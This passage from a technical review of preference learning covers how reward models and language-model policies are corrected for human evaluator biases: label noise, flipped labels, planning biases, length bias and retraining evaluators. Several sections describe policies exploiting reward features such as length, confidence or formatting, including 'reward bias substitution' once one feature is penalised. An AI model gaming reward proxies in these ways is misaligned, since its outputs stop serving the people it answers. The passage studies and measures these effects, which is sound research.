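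| β of the three biased labels | Fitted gap, A minus B |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.10 |
| 0.5 | −0.58 |
| 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.64 |

A ranks ahead when the biased labels have a β below one third. But if all four labels prefer B, no positive β can put A ahead, because the labels contain no evidence that A is better.

Horter and colleagues used this 3:1 ratio in their main experiments. They took questions from two collections designed to trigger cognitive biases, BRU (205 questions about eight biases) and CogBias (about 29,000 questions about 29 biases). A typical question describes Linda, an outspoken woman who cares about social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, although it can't be more likely than the first. For each question, the researchers created three labels favoring the biased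 answer and one favoring the correct answer, without asking people to judge the pairs. They trained a reward model on the labels and then a policy on its scores.

| | Correct answers, CogBias | Correct answers, BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with β = 1 | 1.8% | about 10% |
| Trained with β set by the detector | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Before any of this training, the model answered 42.4% of the CogBias questions correctly. Training with a fixed β of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, or with random values, was about as bad as training with β = 1. A fixed β gives biased and correct labels the same weight, and random values don't favor the correct ones. With five biased labels for each correct one, the model trained with the detector's β still answered 53.5% of the questions correctly.

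An ablation on BRU supports this explanation. The policy gave 9.4% correct answers when β depended only on whether the question was likely to trigger a bias, no better than with β = 1, and 54.6% when β depended only on whether the chosen answer looked biased. If β depends only on the question, a tricky question lowers it equally for people who fall for the trick and people who don't, so the detector has to examine the choice itself.

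The method depends on that detector's accuracy. On CogBias, the detector identified the more biased of two answers 82% of the time, after the researchers used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find the biases it consistently got backwards and reverse its choices on them. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with β = 1. For the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the share was at most one point higher. Since three quarters of the training labels were wrong, most of the information about which answers were correct must have come from the detector. Comparing the method with training directly on the detector's choices would show how much those labels contributed.

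What counts as an error therefore depends on the detector. This is fairly safe for questions with a provably correct answer, like the one about Linda, but not for judging whether an answer is too long. Language models used as judges have their own biases, and a detector biased toward flattery could give a low β to people who rejected flattering answers. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but they defend doing so for biases that psychologists have studied extensively.

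### Reversing a label

Reversing a suspicious label requires a different formula. Luo and colleagues give each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1, so that the probability of the recorded label is

wp + (1 − w)(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the model gives to that label without errors. A weight of 1 trusts the label, one half ignores it, and 0 reverses it. The algorithm lowers the weight only when the fitted model strongly disagrees with the label.

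A single label gives little evidence about whether it is wrong. Luo and colleagues prove that even if the true reward gap d is known, and flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely, the best possible test for a flipped label is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(d)). This error rate is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3, so no method can reliably identify flipped labels when the two rewards are close.

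They also trained a language model on UltraFeedback with random flips and compared its answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. With 30% flips, ordinary DPO won 34.5% of the time and their method won 55.1%. An earlier method, *PLC-DPO* (2026), which treats each pair as a mixture of correct, flipped and tied, won 54.0%. Without any added flips, the two methods still won 52.8% and 53.8%, so some of their advantage is unrelated to the flips. With 30% flips, only half of the total correction in Luo and colleagues' method fell on flipped pairs. *PLC-DPO* performed about as well even though its share was 30%, no better than chance. Success against random flips is therefore weak evidence that a method can find the wrong labels.

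When the flips depended on an irrelevant feature, Luo and colleagues' method reduced the error in direction only slightly, from about 34 degrees to 32. The method starts from an ordinary fit to all the labels, so that fit must point roughly the right way. If most of the labels favor length over quality, the first fit will too, and the method may reverse the labels from people who chose the better, shorter answer. To prevent this, the model of the evaluator needs an explicit term for length.

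## Modeling and removing structured error

An explicit term for length corrects only errors that vary with length. A designer can also model how people plan, train a network to learn people's errors, or change how people judge. No one can tell from the labels alone which part of a judgment is an error, so every approach depends on an assumption that doesn't come from the labels.

| Approach | What the designer must assume |
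|---|---|
| Build known biases into the likelihood | The list of possible biases includes the ones people have |
| Learn the errors from data | People err the same way across tasks, and either choose fairly well or have known goals in some tasks |
| Add a term for a feature | The feature is measurable, and the designer knows how much of its effect is error |
| Change how people judge | People can follow the new method, and it still expresses what they want |

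### Inferring preferences and biases together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modeled people who walk through a small town to find lunch. A person in the model may have false beliefs about which restaurants are open, and may discount hyperbolically. A *naive* planner doesn't foresee giving in to temptation, while a *sophisticated* planner foresees it and takes another route. The learner infers all of this together with the person's preferences:

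1. List possible values for each unknown: the worth of each restaurant, the person's beliefs, the type of planner, the steepness of discounting and the amount of noise.
2. Give every combination a prior probability.
3. Calculate how likely each combination makes the observed walk, multiply by the prior, and rescale the results to sum to 1.
4. To find the probability that the person prefers one restaurant, add up the combinations in which it is worth more.

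In one example, Alice sets out on the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store on the way and eats there instead. An identical donut store was closer to her starting point. If she had only wanted a donut, she would have gone to the closer store, and if the donuts hadn't tempted her, she would have walked on to the cafe. A learner that doesn't model temptation has to treat her walk as noise.

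Suppose Alice divides each restaurant's worth by one plus the number of steps to it. The closer donut store is two steps from her start and the cafe is five. She heads for the cafe, so cafe/6 must exceed donut/3, which makes the cafe worth more than twice as much as a donut. When she reaches the door of the second donut store, the cafe is still two steps away. She goes into the donut store, so the donut must exceed cafe/3. The learner infers that the cafe is worth between two and three times as much as a donut.

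Evans and colleagues also gave their model three walks by one person, who ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once. The model put the probability that the person preferred the cafe at 59%, while a model that didn't account for temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of seven points. This supports the model only weakly, because an even split is within the margin. The comparison also tests only whether the model agrees with human intuition, and they could both be wrong about what the walker wanted.

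When a model has more unknowns, there are more ways to explain the same behavior. If someone takes a long route to the cafe past a closed noodle shop, they may have been avoiding donuts or may have thought the noodle shop was open. The model keeps both possibilities, which is better than false certainty but may leave a designer without an answer. The amount of computation also grows quickly, since six unknowns with ten values each give a million combinations.

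*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) applies joint inference to language models' choices in three games that trade off a player's own payoff against other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. It estimates the weights on these goals together with discounting, one-step planning, a habit of repeating the last action, and occasional lapses. The joint model predicted unseen choices better than one that assumed optimal planning, and a model fitted in one game had some predictive value in the others.

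Some of these explanations overlap, however. Someone who plans one step ahead acts exactly like someone with a discount factor of zero, so accurately predicting their short-sighted choices doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Learning the errors from data

A designer who doesn't know which biases to list could try to learn them. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to act as the person's planner. The network predicts what the person will do from a map and a reward. Its layers imitate repeated use of the Bellman equation, but training can change the calculation to match the person's mistakes.

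Any reward can fit any behavior under some planner, so they needed further assumptions. Both of their algorithms assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. The first also requires some tasks with known rewards, which it uses to train the network. It then freezes the network and searches for the rewards that best explain the person's behavior in the other tasks. The second instead assumes that people are close to optimal. It first trains the network on simulated optimal behavior, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behavior.

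Shah and colleagues tested the algorithms on 12 simulated people in random 14 × 14 grids. Six made no random errors. Of these, one was optimal, one myopic, one overconfident, and one underconfident, and two were hyperbolic discounters, one naive and one sophisticated. The other six were noisy versions of the first six. The learner had 8,000 demonstrations, 7,000 of which came with known rewards for the first algorithm. The table shows the percentage of the maximum true reward that a planner earned by using the learned reward.

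| Learner | Average for people without noise | Average for noisy people |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choices | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choices | 75% | 85% |
| First algorithm, with some known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Second algorithm, with no known rewards | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimal choices | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner mostly saved the designer from guessing whether people were noisy. A designer who guessed correctly would have earned 87% and 85% with a fixed assumption, almost the same as the second algorithm. The first algorithm did seven points better with noisy people, but it needed thousands of known rewards. Without the initial training on optimal behavior, the second algorithm earned only 3%, because nothing kept it from choosing absurd explanations.

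Shah and colleagues conclude that using an approximate network loses much more than learning the bias gains. The exact planner's nine-point lead supports this for people without noise. For noisy people, however, the same planner lost half the reward because it assumed optimal choices, so exact calculation helps only when the assumption behind it is roughly right.

### Mistakes that repeat

The Boltzmann model treats each choice as a fresh draw, but people have habits. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, assume that a person randomly picks a whole policy and then sticks to it:

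P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π)),

where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. Good policies are more likely, but someone who has picked a slightly bad one will keep making the same mistake, so their past actions help to predict their future ones.

Suppose a commuter's route A is worse than route B by 1, and β = 1. Under the ordinary model, the chance of taking A tomorrow is 27%, even if the commuter has taken it four days in a row. Now suppose that each commuter has a usual route, chosen with those same odds, and takes it 90% of the time. The chance of taking A is then 32% before any observations and 90% after the commuter takes A four days in a row.

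Laidlaw and Dragan assumed a known reward and left reward learning for later work, but the commuter example suggests how modeling habits would change it. If a learner starts out thinking A and B are equally likely to be better by 1, then after seeing the commuter choose A on four days, the ordinary model gives a 98% probability that A is better, because it treats each day as independent evidence. The habit model gives only 73%, since all four days reflect one choice of habit. An evaluator who always settles close calls the same way could mislead a learner just as the commuter does.

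Real policies are too complicated to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a network that takes a random vector as an extra input and produces a different policy for each vector. They rewarded the network for producing policies that were successful and varied. The predictor then used a person's actions to infer which policies they might be following.

They tested predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing. The new model could learn about the player only from the current game, which lasted under three minutes, but it predicted actions almost as well as a network trained on many other people's games. It also produced better partners for a simulated human player. Adapting to the player's habits doesn't explain that improvement, because partners that could remember the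 player's earlier actions did about as well as those that couldn't.

### Correcting for a feature

Planning models do little to explain why someone prefers a long or flattering answer. For these errors, the designer can fit the additive feature model from earlier, with a coefficient λ for length, and then use only the reward r to score answers. The correction works if λ captures the error and leaves any real value of length in r.

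In the earlier example, the better answer is 300 words shorter and its log-odds of winning are −0.5. In a second pair with the same true gap of 1 and the same bonus of 0.5 per 100 words, the better answer is 300 words *longer*, so its log-odds are 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The table shows the corrected gap in favor of the better answer.

| Assumed λ per 100 words | Better answer is shorter | Better answer is longer |
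|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | −0.2 |

Any λ between about 0.17 and 0.83 ranks both pairs correctly, so a rough estimate of λ is enough here. Above that range, the correction ranks the worse answer higher whenever the better one is much longer.

*ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model with two outputs, or heads, using a loss designed to put length in one and quality in the other. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality head. The designer doesn't have to choose λ directly, but the loss still determines how much of a longer answer's value is attributed to quality.

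Ferrara and colleagues apply the same idea to DPO. Their loss for each label is

−ln σ(u + θΔf),

where θ is the evaluator's bias toward a declared attribute. Δf is 1 if only the chosen answer has the attribute, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 otherwise. The term u is the policy's implied reward gap:

u = τ[ln(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))].

Each label pushes the policy towards the chosen answer with a strength proportional to the factor σ(−u − θΔf). Suppose two answers are equally good, but evaluators with θ = 1 pick the one with the attribute 73% of the time. When training starts, u = 0, so the factor is 0.27 for the 73% of labels that favor the attribute and 0.73 for the other 27%, and their effects cancel. Ordinary DPO starts with a factor of 0.5 for every label, so the majority moves the policy towards the attribute.

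Ferrara and colleagues tested the method on a known bias by adding signatures to answers and simulating evaluators who favored certain names. Ordinary DPO raised a small language model's probability of signing with a woman's name from 50% to 96%, while the corrected version, BA-DPO, raised it to only 55%. Across two models and two attributes, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift without clearly lowering a reward model's ratings of the answers.

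They also tested length corrections on the human labels in MultiPref. The last column shows how much better the trained policy's implied rewards predicted human choices when the answers differed greatly in length than when they didn't. A large positive gap suggests the policy has learned the evaluators' length bias.

| Method, small model | Average answer, in tokens | Accuracy gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
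| Before preference training | 289 | not reported |
| Ordinary DPO | 385 | 12.6 |
| BA-DPO, one bias for all evaluators | 341 | 1.9 |
| R-DPO, a length penalty | 311 | −4.0 |
| SamPO, another length correction | 421 | 8.8 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the added length and most of the gap. The penalty shortened answers more, but its negative gap suggests it trained the policy to favor short answers. On the small model, BA-DPO got the same average quality rating as ordinary DPO. On a larger model, its rating fell from 6.5 to 6.1, but the judge's ratings rose with length, so the drop may not reflect a loss of quality.

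The labels can't determine how large the evaluators' shared bias is, so BA-DPO by default keeps the attribute about as common as it was before preference training. Any bias the model already had therefore remains. A designer can set a different target but has to justify it. The method also corrects only the attributes the designer declares.

### When a correction creates another problem

Removing one feature from a reward can make a policy exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and subtracted up to 8 reward points per 100 tokens.

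| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 = chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a designer who tested only those would have missed the damage. Training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, which shows that the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models score the resulting, more confident answers higher. The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations, such as shorter answers leaving less room for reasoning.

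R-DPO caused a similar problem in Ferrara and colleagues' tests. At its published strength, it shortened answers to 138 tokens, but 70% of them contained formatting such as headings or lists, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO.

Tests on the original preference data can't reliably detect substitution, because the effect depends on which answers the policy can give. Suppose the learned reward is length plus confidence plus quality, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The true reward is quality alone, and the correction removes length. If the base policy's answers follow a normal distribution and τ = 1, removing length lowers the average length by 1 and the average of any other feature by that feature's correlation with length.

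| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

These correlations describe the base policy's answers, not the answers in the test set, so the same reward model, correction and test results are compatible with all four rows. Lamparth and colleagues prove that even knowing the true reward of every answer in the test set doesn't help determine which row applies.

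A better test trains one policy with the correction and one without it, then compares their answers. The designer can instead use each reward to choose the best of many answers, which takes less compute. The designer should measure true quality as accurately as possible, along with other features that might change. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using at least two base policies from different model families. This can rule out substitution only among the features the designer measures.

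None of the 30 published corrections surveyed came with enough evidence to certify success. Five reduced the true reward in at least one setting. Another 12 reported better policies but didn't check enough other features, and the remaining 13 didn't measure whether the policy's true reward improved. These last 25 may have succeeded, but nobody has shown that they didn't cause substitution.

The researchers also retested a published length calibration on five reward models. When they pooled answers to different prompts, the calibration cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy selects among answers to the *same* prompt, and in that comparison four of the five models tended to score shorter answers higher after the calibration. For three of those four, the correlation was stronger than before. In one case, accuracy on math problems fell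 by 3.6 points.

### Changing how people judge

A designer can also leave the likelihood unchanged and help people judge in the way it assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried rewording the question, showing people the relevant numbers, and training them to calculate those numbers. All of the experiments used games whose rewards the participants had learned.

| Intervention | People per group | Closer to summed reward? | Closer to decision regret? |
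|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number for each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Train people, then test in the same game | 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Train people, then test in a new game | 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | No clear change |
| Change the question | 9 | Slightly, p < 0.05 | No significant change |

Showing the numbers isn't practical, because a designer who could calculate them would already know the reward. Training is practical, but decision regret takes effort to calculate, and participants who had learned it reported more trouble concentrating in the new game. Their choices may also have had less room to improve, because even without training, people in the new game followed decision regret more closely than trained people followed summed reward.

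Closer agreement with a model doesn't always produce a better reward. In the original game, people trained to use summed reward followed that model more closely, but their labels were worse for learning. Knox and colleagues found that preferences based on summed reward can fail to show whether a task should end quickly or go on forever, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse labels to this problem. Training someone to ignore what happens after a clip can remove information that the learner needs.

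Another objection is that training may change what evaluators want, not just how they express it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change only the expression, and in a game with assigned points they plausibly do. But evaluators of political or medical answers have their own values. If they are told that a good answer is brief, some may only report their preferences differently, while others may come to value brevity more. Labels collected after the training don't show which has happened. A designer could ask a separate group for unguided judgments with written reasons, and check later whether trained evaluators still endorse their choices when they aren't asked to follow a rule.

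### Choosing a correction

The following order puts the corrections that need the fewest assumptions first.

1. Change the data collection if that removes the error directly. Randomizing the order of answers, hiding suggested scores and waiting for outcomes all work without an estimate of how large the error is.
2. Test for the errors that remain. If no identifiable feature predicts them, keep the noise model and fit β on tasks with known answers. Ghosal and colleagues found that this can help even when people have some systematic biases. Keep the noise model too if an error is harmless or too small to measure. With 400 independent, evenly split comparisons, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.1, so the data can't reliably reveal a bias of 0.05.
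3. Add one term if the error follows a measurable feature and people can say when that feature has real value. Estimate the coefficient from pairs that differ in little else. Then train policies with and without the correction, and compare their accuracy and other features.
4. Model the process if people are judging sequences of actions, there is independent evidence for a particular bias, and the reward has only a few unknowns. Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest that the right type of bias with the wrong size is usually better than a confident Boltzmann model. Learning the whole planner makes sense only with many similar tasks, preferably including some with known rewards.
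5. Collect a different kind of data if two explanations fit equally well but would lead to different policies. For example, if lawyers prefer longer documents, another thousand comparisons won't show whether they value the extra analysis or just the length. Asking them to mark which passages they would keep, and having other lawyers check whether those passages are correct and useful, could help to answer that question.
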